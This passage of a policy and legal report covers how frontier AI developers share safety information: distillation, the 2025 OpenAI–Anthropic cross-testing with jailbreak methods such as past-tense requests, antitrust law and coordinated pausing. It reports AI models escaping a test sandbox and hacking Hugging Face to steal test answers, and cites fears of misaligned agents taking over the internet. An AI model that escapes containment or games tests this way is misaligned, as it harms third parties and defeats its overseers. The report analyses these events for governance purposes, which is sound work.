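Sharing helps because distillation is hard to recognise from inside one company. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes several methods. A distiller might ask a model to write out its reasoning on difficult science problems, or have it grade answers and explain the grading in full. In another method, the distiller trains a separate program to tell the original model's answers from those of the student model learning to imitate it, and adjusts the student until the program can't. The Forum acknowledges that each method also has harmless uses, which makes detection difficult.

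For example, a distiller might send three million questions through 3,000 accounts spread over three companies. Each account would ask only 1,000 questions, which is normal for a busy customer. The pattern would be much easier to see if the companies shared information and found the same unusual wording in accounts on all three services. The companies have not disclosed which details they exchange.

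The safety argument is that a student model can pick up the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole told Congress that distillation could speed up the work of foreign rivals whose models might then be used against the United States. He also warned that anyone can misuse an openly released distilled model without safeguards to stop them. This is a serious concern if the student has learned to carry out cyberattacks or help design biological weapons.

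But the companies would want to stop distillation even if it were safe. Developing a frontier model is very expensive, and a competitor that copies one can charge less for similar performance. Bloomberg described the effort as a response to competitors seeking an edge in the AI race. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) emphasised the companies' worry that imitations could threaten national security, and surely both motives are real.

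The Forum's definition doesn't clearly separate risks to public safety from breaches of a developer's terms of service. The Forum distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation largely by whether the developer gave permission, and calls those who distil without it "malicious actors". A small firm that trained a customer-service bot on a frontier model's answers could break the terms of service as much as a military contractor would, while posing almost no risk to public safety. The list of abilities that distillers seek has the same problem. It includes advanced coding, which matters for cyberattacks, but also mathematical reasoning, which the Forum connects to weapons only by noting that it "may have an impact" on relevant fields of science.

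Under the agreement, information about a distillation campaign would most naturally count as a threat, because the distiller gains access that the developer has not authorised. Detecting and blocking the accounts would be a covered use if the aim were security. The case for calling it security is good when the distiller wants dangerous abilities or plans to release a powerful model without safeguards, but much weaker when the only likely harm is to the developer's sales. The Forum has not explained how members tell these situations apart. The legal limits also seem unsettled, since Meserole specifically mentioned distillation in a footnote to his request to Congress for antitrust guidance.

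Sharing information may not be enough to stop distillation. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues that industry defences are necessary but insufficient. It also recommends export controls, because distillation at scale takes a lot of computing power.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Companies can also share findings without going through the Forum. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its own models, such as filters, so they would not interfere with the tests.

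OpenAI's tests covered four subjects.

| Subject | What OpenAI tested | Main result for the Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether a model keeps to its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them | As good as OpenAI's best models, or slightly better |
| Jailbreaks | Whether a model resists attempts to get forbidden content | Somewhat below o3 and o4-mini, though grading errors explained much of the gap |
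| Hallucination | Whether a model makes up facts | Refused to answer up to 70% of the time, but often got it wrong when it did answer |
| Scheming | Whether a model behaves deceptively in scenarios designed to tempt it | Sonnet 4 was among the best, along with o3, but Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on |

In the main jailbreak test, OpenAI tried about 20 variations of each of 60 forbidden questions, or roughly 1,200 attempts per model. The Claude models were most vulnerable to requests in the past tense. They would refuse to explain how to do something harmful but might explain how people used to do it. This worked more consistently on OpenAI's own GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and at least once on o4-mini, which explained in detail how restaurant owners had faked their hygiene records.

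OpenAI used an automated grader for this test. After reading many of the apparent failures, its staff concluded that most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models came from grading errors. In one case, a landlord wanted a polite excuse for turning away families and disabled people. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants and explained what anti-discrimination law required, but the grader counted this as a successful jailbreak. If OpenAI had sent Anthropic only the raw scores, Anthropic's engineers might have spent weeks on a weakness that barely existed.

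According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models found that o3 behaved most robustly, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Neither company found a seriously misaligned model. VentureBeat summarised the joint result as showing that reasoning models resist jailbreaks better than general chat models. That is broadly right, but there were exceptions, such as one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests in which the Claude models did better with reasoning disabled.

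OpenAI was right to warn against sweeping conclusions. Each company knew its own models far better than the other's. In one instruction hierarchy test, OpenAI reused attacks that its testers had developed against its own models, which gave Claude an advantage. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the results do not show how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 earlier that month, too late to include in the tests, so the findings were somewhat dated when they appeared.

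Still, the exercise had advantages over the Forum's channel. Anyone could read the results, including the eight signatories of the September 2023 commitments and every government. The exercise also covered subjects such as hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which do not fit the Forum's categories. OpenAI said Anthropic's scenarios had tested its models in areas that OpenAI itself did not prioritise. But attackers can also read published results, so publishing works less well for a dangerous jailbreak that nobody has fixed.

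The two companies remained competitors. Dataconomy reported that after the research Anthropic cut off a separate OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI was using it to improve competing products in violation of the terms of service. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said this was unrelated to the joint tests. The episode still shows why companies want limits on use, because a developer that gives a rival access for safety testing has to trust that the rival won't use it for anything else.

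### Noise, lateness and silence

A company can share too much. The Forum's May 2026 brief warns of low-value "noise", which arrives without the context or priority people need to act on it. Suppose each of the other five members sends a company 100 jailbreaks a month, and an engineer needs an hour to check each one. Checking all of them would take 500 hours a month, which is full-time work for about three engineers. If only five of the 500 were dangerous, the company might not get to them for weeks. Meserole therefore advised Congress to focus on "signal rather than volume".

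One remedy is to rate jailbreaks before sending them. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a framework for rating jailbreaks that unlock cyberattack capabilities. It combines scores for the amount and range of capability a jailbreak unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is for others to discover. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compared it to CVSS, the system security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. Anthropic had published an early draft of a similar framework in July, written with partners in a programme that gives cyber defenders access to its models.

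A shared rating would help a recipient decide what to read first, but only if different people gave the same jailbreak similar scores. The Forum is still testing whether they do. The framework also doesn't cover jailbreaks that help with biological weapons.

Companies can also share information too late. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. OpenAI revealed days later that its models were responsible, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. The models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Anthropic found that its models had escaped too.

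Other developers running similar tests needed to hear about the escape quickly, because their test environments might have had the same weakness. The escape fits the Forum's category of capabilities of concern because it involved both cyberattacks and autonomy. It is unknown when OpenAI realised what had happened or whether it warned other members before its public statement. Hugging Face would not have received a warning through the Forum, because it is not a member.

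Outsiders cannot see when information fails to reach those who need it, or tell why. The company may have decided not to share it or, as the Forum points out, nobody may have had the job of receiving it or acting on it.

The alleged jailbreak that led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 shows how little outsiders can tell about what members share. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, researchers at Amazon allegedly found the jailbreak, and the government responded with export controls. Amazon and Anthropic are both members of the Forum, and their agreement covers jailbreaks that enable cyberattacks. Amazon may have told Anthropic through the Forum, told it directly, or gone to the government first. If Amazon used the Forum's channel, sharing did not prevent a crisis, although Anthropic may have had very little time to act. If it didn't,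 two members bypassed the agreement in the kind of case it was written for.

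## Checking an exchange against antitrust law

The Forum's six members are competitors, so US antitrust law applies whenever one of them privately tells another about its models. The information-sharing pledge did not exempt them. Most safety information they might exchange is probably legal to share. But by late 2026 the federal antitrust agencies appeared to have published no guidance on sharing AI risks, and they had withdrawn the general guidance that companies used to rely on.

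### What section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits agreements between separate parties that restrain trade, whether they are contracts, trusts or conspiracies. Read literally, it would forbid many ordinary business deals, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints.

A violation requires an agreement between separate companies. Suppose OpenAI announces that it is delaying a model because the model is too good at hacking, and Google then decides on its own to delay a similar one. The public gets both models later, but Google has not broken section 1, because it made no agreement with OpenAI. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts have refused to treat this kind of tacit coordination as a violation. But an informal, unwritten understanding is enough to count as an agreement,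 and a court can infer one from what the companies did.

Under the per se rule, courts treat some agreements as illegal whatever their motives or effects. Price fixing is the standard example, and courts usually treat agreements to divide up customers or restrict output the same way. Felstead imagines two leading AI companies that agree on a minimum price for their safest models. Even if they set the minimum to pay for safety research, a court could condemn the agreement without considering that purpose.

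For most other agreements, courts use the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition.

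Public safety carries little weight in this test. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected this defence. One antitrust expert in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection of expert opinions, cited the case as a possible bar to restricting competition for the sake of safety. So a company defending an exchange of jailbreaks could not rely on having prevented a chemical attack. It would do better to show that the exchange left competition intact, or that customers got a more secure product.

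The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil antitrust cases, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal ones. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. Businesses and individuals can sue too, and they bring most antitrust cases.

A private plaintiff who wins gets treble damages, which are three times the actual loss. Four consumers are seeking treble damages in a suit over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Private suits are a large part of the legal risk because a favorable statement from the Justice Department doesn't prevent them.

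### When exchanging information is illegal by itself

Competitors can violate section 1 of the Sherman Act without agreeing on a price or a production limit, because an agreement to exchange information also counts as an agreement under that section.

Suppose two AI companies each charge $10 for a certain amount of use. Each is thinking of cutting its price to $8 because it expects the other to do so. Their sales directors talk, and each learns that the other has no plans to cut. Both companies keep charging $10. Neither has promised anything, but their customers pay 25% more than they would have at $8.

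The Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes for a similar practice in United States v. Container Corporation of America (1969). The companies had told each other, on request, the latest prices they had offered to particular customers. Although they had not agreed to charge the same amount, the Court held that the exchange itself broke the law because it tended to stabilise prices in a market with a few dominant sellers.

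Nine years later, in United States v. United States Gypsum Company, the Court explained that such exchanges are not always illegal and can make a market more competitive. It said their effect on competition depends largely on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. Sharing current or future prices is dangerous, especially when the information identifies the company and customers cannot see it. Sharing old, averaged or purely technical information is much safer.

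An information exchange among frontier AI companies looks risky under antitrust law because so few companies build the most capable models. The content of safety information usually looks acceptable, since a description of a jailbreak, for example, contains nothing about prices. But some safety information also reveals a company's plans.

### Four exchanges, from safest to riskiest

A jailbreak signature is a pattern that lets a filter recognise a particular jailbreak, such as an odd string of characters or a recurring sequence of requests. A company that receives one from a rival learns nothing about the rival's prices, customers or next product. It can still compete in every way it did before, and its product becomes more secure. A plaintiff would probably struggle to show harm to competition.

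The companies could still face an antitrust claim if they also exchanged the names of customers who had used the jailbreak and agreed not to serve them, because the excluded customers might call the agreement a boycott. A company can avoid most of this risk by passing on the evidence and letting each recipient decide for itself whether to serve those customers.

An incident report needs more editing. Suppose a company's model broke out of a test environment because of a misconfigured server. Other developers need to know about the server, what the model did and how the company stopped it, but not which customer was waiting for the model, how much revenue the company lost or when it expects to resume sales. Felstead thinks sharing incident reports is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, which seems right if lawyers or trained staff remove the commercial details first.

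Commercially sensitive information is harder to remove from test results on an unreleased model, because the dangerous capability may itself be commercially sensitive. If a company tells its rivals that its next model completes 80% of a set of hacking tasks, while its current one completes 30%, they learn that the next model is probably also much better at programming. One rival might speed up work on its own model, which would be good for customers. Another might learn that it is further ahead than it thought and decide that it can wait, which would be bad for customers.

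Felstead writes in a footnote that access to non-public models might let a competitor infer market-sensitive information. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the details would matter a great deal. The company could reduce the risk by reporting only that the model had crossed a danger threshold, or by sending the results to safety staff who have no part in product decisions. The Forum's covered uses also help, because they forbid a recipient from using the results to plan its own products. But companies would have to follow them, and a plaintiff's lawyers would certainly ask for proof that they had.

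A planned release date is the riskiest of the four because it concerns future competition, customers don't have it, and rivals can act on it immediately. If one company privately tells another that it will release a model in June, and the other then delays its own release from April to June, a plaintiff could argue that the two agreed to restrict output. A court that found such an agreement might condemn it under the per se rule. Felstead gives projected release dates and pricing plans as examples of commercially sensitive material that could soften competition.

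Companies sometimes have a real safety reason to discuss release timing. One may want the others to fix a shared flaw before it releases a model that could exploit that flaw. But it could ask them to fix the flaw within 30 days without telling them its launch plans. Because this would bring nearly the same safety benefit, the company would struggle to justify sharing its launch date under the rule of reason.

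### How the official guidance disappeared

For years, companies could consult safe harbours, which describe conduct that an agency says it will not normally challenge. The best known one for information exchanges came from the agencies' policy statements on health care, issued in the 1990s. It covered surveys of prices and costs if a third party ran them and the data was more than three months old. At least five providers had to contribute to each published figure, none could account for more than 25% of it, and readers had to be unable to identify any provider's data. Companies in other industries used these conditions as a rule of thumb.

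The agencies withdrew the statements in 2023. According to the law firm BakerHostetler, they found that the statements' safe harbours no longer reflected "market realities". The Justice Department withdrew them on 3 February and the FTC on 14 July, one week before the first seven companies signed the White House commitments. This safe harbour was therefore gone when the companies pledged to share information.

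The loss probably made little difference to the companies. Information about a new jailbreak from one identifiable company could not have met conditions designed for old, averaged data. The companies also had less need of protection because they would be sharing jailbreaks rather than prices.

On 11 December 2024 the agencies withdrew their broader 2000 *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) reported that the agencies considered the guidelines out of date and partly based on policy statements they had already withdrawn. The agencies offered no replacement and told companies to review the statutes and court decisions themselves. According to another firm, ArentFox Schiff, the FTC's commissioners voted three to two along party lines, with the Democrats in favour of withdrawal.

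The guidelines included safe harbours for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of a market, and for research where there were at least three independent rival efforts. Felstead thinks these safe harbours would probably not have helped frontier AI companies. The companies lost more when the guidelines' general method disappeared. Under that method, the agencies would apply the rule of reason to a restriction that was reasonably necessary to a beneficial collaboration, even if they might otherwise treat it as illegal per se. A lawyer could cite that in a memo approving a joint safety project.

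The Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement despite the loss of the guidelines, and the Forum announced it less than four months after that loss.

The agencies began work on a replacement in 2026. They opened a public inquiry on 23 February, according to the American Action Forum, a policy institute. In the FTC's announcement, Chairman Andrew Ferguson said the previous administration's decision had "left millions of businesses in the dark". The agencies asked for comments by 24 April on what new guidance should cover, and suggested information and data sharing as a possible topic. RAND, the Law Reform Institute and several other organisations asked the agencies to address AI security.

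In July the agencies were still revising the guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In August, Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reported that they had issued nothing on AI security. The agencies do not appear to have published replacement guidelines by early December 2026. They can move faster, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they issued a joint statement on collaboration between competitors. The law firm Pillsbury cites that statement as an example of guidance for a particular need.

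### What protection is available

A company that wants more certainty has several options, but none of them clearly covers the whole of the information-sharing pledge.

| Protection | What it covers | What it does for a company | Main gap for AI risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 policy statement | Cybersecurity threat information | Indicates that the two federal agencies are unlikely to object | Does not bind states or private plaintiffs |
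| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Cyber threat indicators and defensive measures | Exempts the exchange from antitrust law | Was not written for dangerous model capabilities, and has lapsed before |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research, testing and standards work | Guarantees the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss | Its main protection requires a contract for a joint venture |
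| Business review letter | A specific plan that a company submits | Gives the Justice Department's present intention | Often takes months and does not bind private plaintiffs |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | Voluntary agreements that help provide for national defence | Gives participants a defence against antitrust claims | Needs the government to start and approve it |
| Senate and House bill of July 2026 | Six kinds of serious AI security risk | Would exempt sharing in good faith | Is not law |

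The two cybersecurity measures are the closest precedents. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share cyber threat information because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust risk. The agencies issued a statement saying that antitrust was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that threat information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The same reasoning applies to a jailbreak signature. But the statement is about attacks on computer systems, so it applies only by analogy to information about a model that gives advice on making nerve agents.

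Congress went further the next year with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, under which companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging a "cyber threat indicator or defensive measure" for cybersecurity purposes. Internet addresses that an attacker used while trying to steal a frontier model would easily qualify. A jailbreak is a harder case, because the user may not be attacking the company's computers. Test results showing that a model can help design a virus are clearly outside the exemption. The Act also excludes exchanges of information about "future competitive planning", which would rule out sharing most release dates.

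It is unclear whether this exemption is still in force in December 2026. The Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November for a short period. Just Security treated it as a working precedent in August 2026. A company should confirm that the Act is in force before relying on the exemption.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is better suited to planned projects than to urgent warnings. If companies make a contract for a joint research venture, courts must judge the venture by the rule of reason. If they also notify the agencies, they can limit damages to the actual loss, so the $300 million in the earlier example would fall to $100 million. Felstead thinks that designing tests together or exchanging technical benchmarks would probably qualify. The Act does not protect agreements to restrict output, or exchanges about prices or marketing that the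 project does not reasonably require.

Just Security argues that this law will generally not help AI companies, because formal contracts often don't suit fast-moving research. That is a good objection when two engineers want to share findings quickly, but it is weaker for the Forum, whose members have already spent a year negotiating a written agreement.

A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department can reply that it does not intend to sue, that it does, or that it declines to say. Even the first reply describes only its present intention, which may change. In 2014 it told CyberPoint, a security company, that it did not intend to challenge a planned platform for exchanging cyber threat information. Felstead reported that apparently no frontier AI company had asked for a letter, and suggested that companies might fear getting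 no clear answer and attracting an investigation.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives the government a more active role. The president can consult companies and approve voluntary agreements that help provide for national defence. Participants then have a defence against antitrust claims over actions they take to carry out the agreement. This could suit a programme to stop foreign governments from stealing models, but it would be a strange basis for everyday exchanges between safety researchers. An administration that disliked the companies could also refuse to approve an agreement.

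### From a one-sentence draft to a bill

The Law Reform Institute, a legal policy group, drafted a Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act in May 2025. Its core sentence exempted the exchange of information or assistance "relating to a frontier model risk" if the purpose was to prevent, investigate or mitigate such a risk. The agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead thought the proposal had "considerable merit", because many AI risks, like cyberattacks, call for rapid warnings.

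Representative Bob Latta used nearly the same title in June 2026 for a proposed amendment, which the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* records. On 23 July he and three other members of Congress, two from each party in all, introduced a longer bill. The text is in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would protect exchanges about six kinds of risk:

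- theft, distillation or use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- AI that substantially reduces people's ability to oversee it or shut it down
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
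- unauthorised access that creates one of these dangers or benefits one of the four countries

Forum members already share information about many of these risks. The bill would cover a jailbreak that gets a model to help with bioweapons, or a warning that an unreleased model can hack networks. It would not cover ordinary fraud, so it leaves out much of what the pledge calls trust and safety risk. It also treats distillation more narrowly than the Forum does, and would probably not cover a small American firm that copied a model's answers to build a customer-service bot.

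Companies would have to share in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, though an insubstantial part of the action could have another purpose. Recipients would have to use the information for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. Price fixing, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information would remain illegal. If sued, companies would have to prove that they had shared in good faith and for that exclusive purpose.

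This last condition limits how much certainty the bill could provide, because a plaintiff could still sue and demand the companies' internal messages to find out why they shared something. The companies should easily win a case over sharing a jailbreak signature. A case over distillation would be harder to win, because blocking a Chinese competitor's accounts also protects the companies' own sales, and a jury might consider that more than an insubstantial purpose.

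The bill is also looser than the 2015 Act in one respect, because its list of forbidden exchanges does not include future competitive planning. A company could therefore argue that it was allowed to share a release date if security was the only reason. This is consistent with another part of the bill, which would let companies agree to delay models after notifying the Justice Department.

The House version went to the Judiciary Committee in July, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9914* (2026). Google publicly supported the July bill in a statement that the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) released. Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to Gold's September report, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). Neither measure appears to have become law by early December.

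### Whether antitrust law blocks safety sharing

AI companies have complained about antitrust uncertainty for years. Felstead quotes a submission in which Anthropic asked regulators to "issue guidance on permissible AI industry safety coordination given current antitrust laws". Anthropic did not ask for an exemption in that passage.

Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that frontier developers risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety information by themselves, so they need a government or private intermediary. An intermediary can help by removing commercial details and keeping records, but it does not make an illegal exchange legal. Competitors also do not always need one. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 and published the results without going through the Forum.

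Felstead's own position is more careful. He thinks that most safety collaboration, including cross-testing and sharing incident reports, would probably survive a legal challenge. He also thinks that uncertainty deters companies anyway. These two views are compatible. Suppose a company's lawyers see a 1% chance that an exchange leads to a case costing $300 million. The expected cost is $3 million, and the company that finds a jailbreak gets little direct benefit from warning its rivals. It could rationally stay silent even though the exchange was 99% likely to cause no trouble. (These figures are invented, and for a simple jailbreak signature the real chance is surely much lower.)

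The evidence that antitrust concerns discourage collaboration comes mostly from people who want the law to change. The Just Security article reports that employees of leading developers often privately blame their lawyers' antitrust concerns for the lack of collaboration. Its authors drafted the original proposal at the Law Reform Institute and advised the July bill's sponsors. The article also explains why the effect might be real. Antitrust analysis depends on detailed facts, so an engineer who wants to call a counterpart at another company may have to wait for a legal review. A busy engineer may not bother, and small companies can afford fewer reviews.

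Meserole gave the most specific evidence in his June 2026 testimony. He said that the Forum's members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all. His account is consistent with Bloomberg's report two months earlier that three members were sharing information to detect distillation. Just Security overlooks that report when it claims that US companies are not collaborating to stop distillation. Separating detection from countermeasures also makes legal sense, because exchanging signs of distillation is sharing technical information, whereas jointly deciding whom to block could expose companies to a boycott claim.

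Antitrust law clearly does not prevent all sharing. The Forum's members have exchanged jailbreaks and other safety information since 2025 without a specific antitrust exemption for AI risks, and they signed their agreement after even the general guidelines had been withdrawn. The exchange appears to be most developed for jailbreaks, where the legal risk is lowest.

It is harder to tell why there is no known exchange about a capability of concern. Antitrust risk is highest for that category, but companies would have commercial reasons to keep quiet even without the Sherman Act. Since either could explain the lack of known exchanges, that lack is poor evidence for either explanation.

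Just Security is right that a business review letter would come too late for an urgent jailbreak, but the Forum could have asked about its whole system once, before anything urgent happened. If it had applied when its lawyers started work in about March 2024 and waited a full year, it would have had an answer by the time its members signed. A letter would not have stopped private suits, but a company that badly wanted to share and was held back mainly by antitrust law would probably have tried to get one.

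Several lawyers think existing law allows more than the companies suggest. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes offer varying degrees of protection for joint safety work. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November collection opposed a special exemption, though many wanted guidance or prompt review letters. The Chamber had asked them about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Such agreements are much riskier than exchanging jailbreaks, so if ordinary antitrust law can deal with them, it can also deal with the exchange of jailbreak signatures.

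Antitrust law therefore reasonably explains why legal reviews are slow and why members are reluctant to discuss unreleased models or joint action against distillers, but it hardly justifies a company's failure to tell the other members about a serious jailbreak it has found.

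## When sharing information becomes an agreement to slow development

Suppose Google finds that one of its unreleased models can break into hospital networks without help, and warns Anthropic. The information-sharing pledge covers this kind of warning. Anthropic can then test its own models and decide what to do. But if the two companies also agree that neither will release such a model before next summer, they have limited what customers can buy, and a court may treat their agreement as an illegal restraint on output. The pledge does not call for such an agreement and would not protect companies that made one.

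In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies publicly called for slower development. Six days later, four of their customers sued.

### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 two AI governance researchers, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, which combines a warning with a halt. Felstead describes its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
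2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer stops training it further. The developer also pauses work on similar models and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers receive notice of the dangerous capability. They pause work on similar models and hold back related research too.
4. During the pause, the developers analyse the capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. They resume only when they meet certain safety thresholds.

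The pledge covers the notice in the third step, but not the pause that follows it. The scheme also conflicts slightly with the pledge, because companies that stop publishing research have less to offer the academics they promised to engage with.

Alaga and Schuett discuss four versions of the scheme, and the legal risk depends mostly on why a company pauses.

| Version | What developers commit to | Likely treatment under antitrust law |
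|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nothing, though the public may press them to pause | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| By contract | Paying a third party to test their models, telling each other about failures, and pausing | Considerable risk that a court condemns it under the per se rule, without weighing its benefits |
| Through a shared auditor | Pausing when the auditor says that their own model or another developer's has failed | Risky, with some chance of a full weighing under the rule of reason |
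| By law | Obeying a legal duty to pause | No violation |

A company takes a serious antitrust risk if it pauses development because it promised a rival that it would, but it can safely pause if it decides to on its own or if the law requires it.

Felstead mentions two situations in which courts may decline to apply the per se rule to a restriction on output. Both come from a 1984 Supreme Court case about televised college football. In the first, the industry could not offer its product without some cooperation, as with sports teams that need common rules to have a game. This does not fit AI well, since companies have sold models for years without agreeing on pauses. In the second, judges have little experience with the type of arrangement. This is more promising for a safety pause, but the court would still judge the pause under the rule of reason, and the college sports association lost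 under that standard.

An arrangement with a shared auditor is the hardest to classify. Suppose an auditor tells four developers that a fifth company's model has failed a test on biological weapons, and all four stop work on similar models. Each company signed a contract only with the auditor, but one company's test result has led the other four to reduce their output. Felstead thinks the companies could reasonably argue for the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and the tests left no room for discretion. He also suggests that such an auditor might count as a standard-setting body, and the law already judges the standards work of those bodies by the rule of reason.

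The existing law on joint research would not protect a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress amend it to allow pauses tied to specific safety triggers, such as a newly discovered capability. The companies would have to agree on each pause through a process that was transparent, time-limited and open to review.

OpenAI has made a promise that falls between a voluntary slowdown and a contractual one. Its charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing on its own. But, as Felstead points out, it would presumably need the rival's consent to assist, and the two companies might then have an agreement to restrict output. The charter is so vague about which projects qualify that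 this may never happen.

### Why safety is a weak defence

Companies that agreed to a pause would want to argue in court that they were preventing a disaster. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) would make that defence very difficult.

The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from bidding against each other on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before negotiating the fee. The Supreme Court rejected the society's argument that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. It held that under the rule of reason, judges consider only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public when it passed the Sherman Act, so an industry that wants an exception has to persuade Congress.

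The usual argument for a coordinated slowdown is that competition pushes AI companies to build powerful models before they can make them safe. The engineers made a very similar argument. The argument for a slowdown may well be true, but a judge could accept it fully and still rule against the companies.

The Court left room for rules that help a market work, such as rules against deceiving clients. AI companies could therefore try to defend a common format for publishing safety test results, because it would help customers compare models. It is harder to see how a joint freeze on releases would help competition. A short pause with a clear trigger would be less restrictive than the engineers' permanent ban on bidding, but its main benefit would still be safety.

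The antitrust expert who cited this case in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection also worried that if safety could justify a restraint, companies might offer many other social goals as excuses.

### The calls for a slower pace

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, started the dispute on 12 September 2026 with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had sharply sped up progress since about the summer. The second was the escape in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. He feared that an equally misaligned but more capable group of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

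Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He admitted that some of the coordination in the second step was "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he wanted the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

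Other executives responded to the essay the same day. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) lists the replies the plaintiffs later quoted. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to the first step. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward.

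On 14 September Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". It is unclear what work he meant. Companies can write safety standards or admit outside evaluators without agreeing to slow down, and they need no exemption for most of that. But Altman had endorsed an essay about slowing down two days earlier, so a reader could easily think he meant slowing down as well.

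The next day, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had already spent several weeks working with the other two companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The three companies were planning their standards body at the time, which could explain that work even if they had no agreement on pace.

### Buist v. Anthropic

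Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September in a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs in the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google belong to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the White House commitments, while SpaceXAI is not a member and did not sign.

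The plaintiffs' only claim is that the four companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want treble damages and an injunction.

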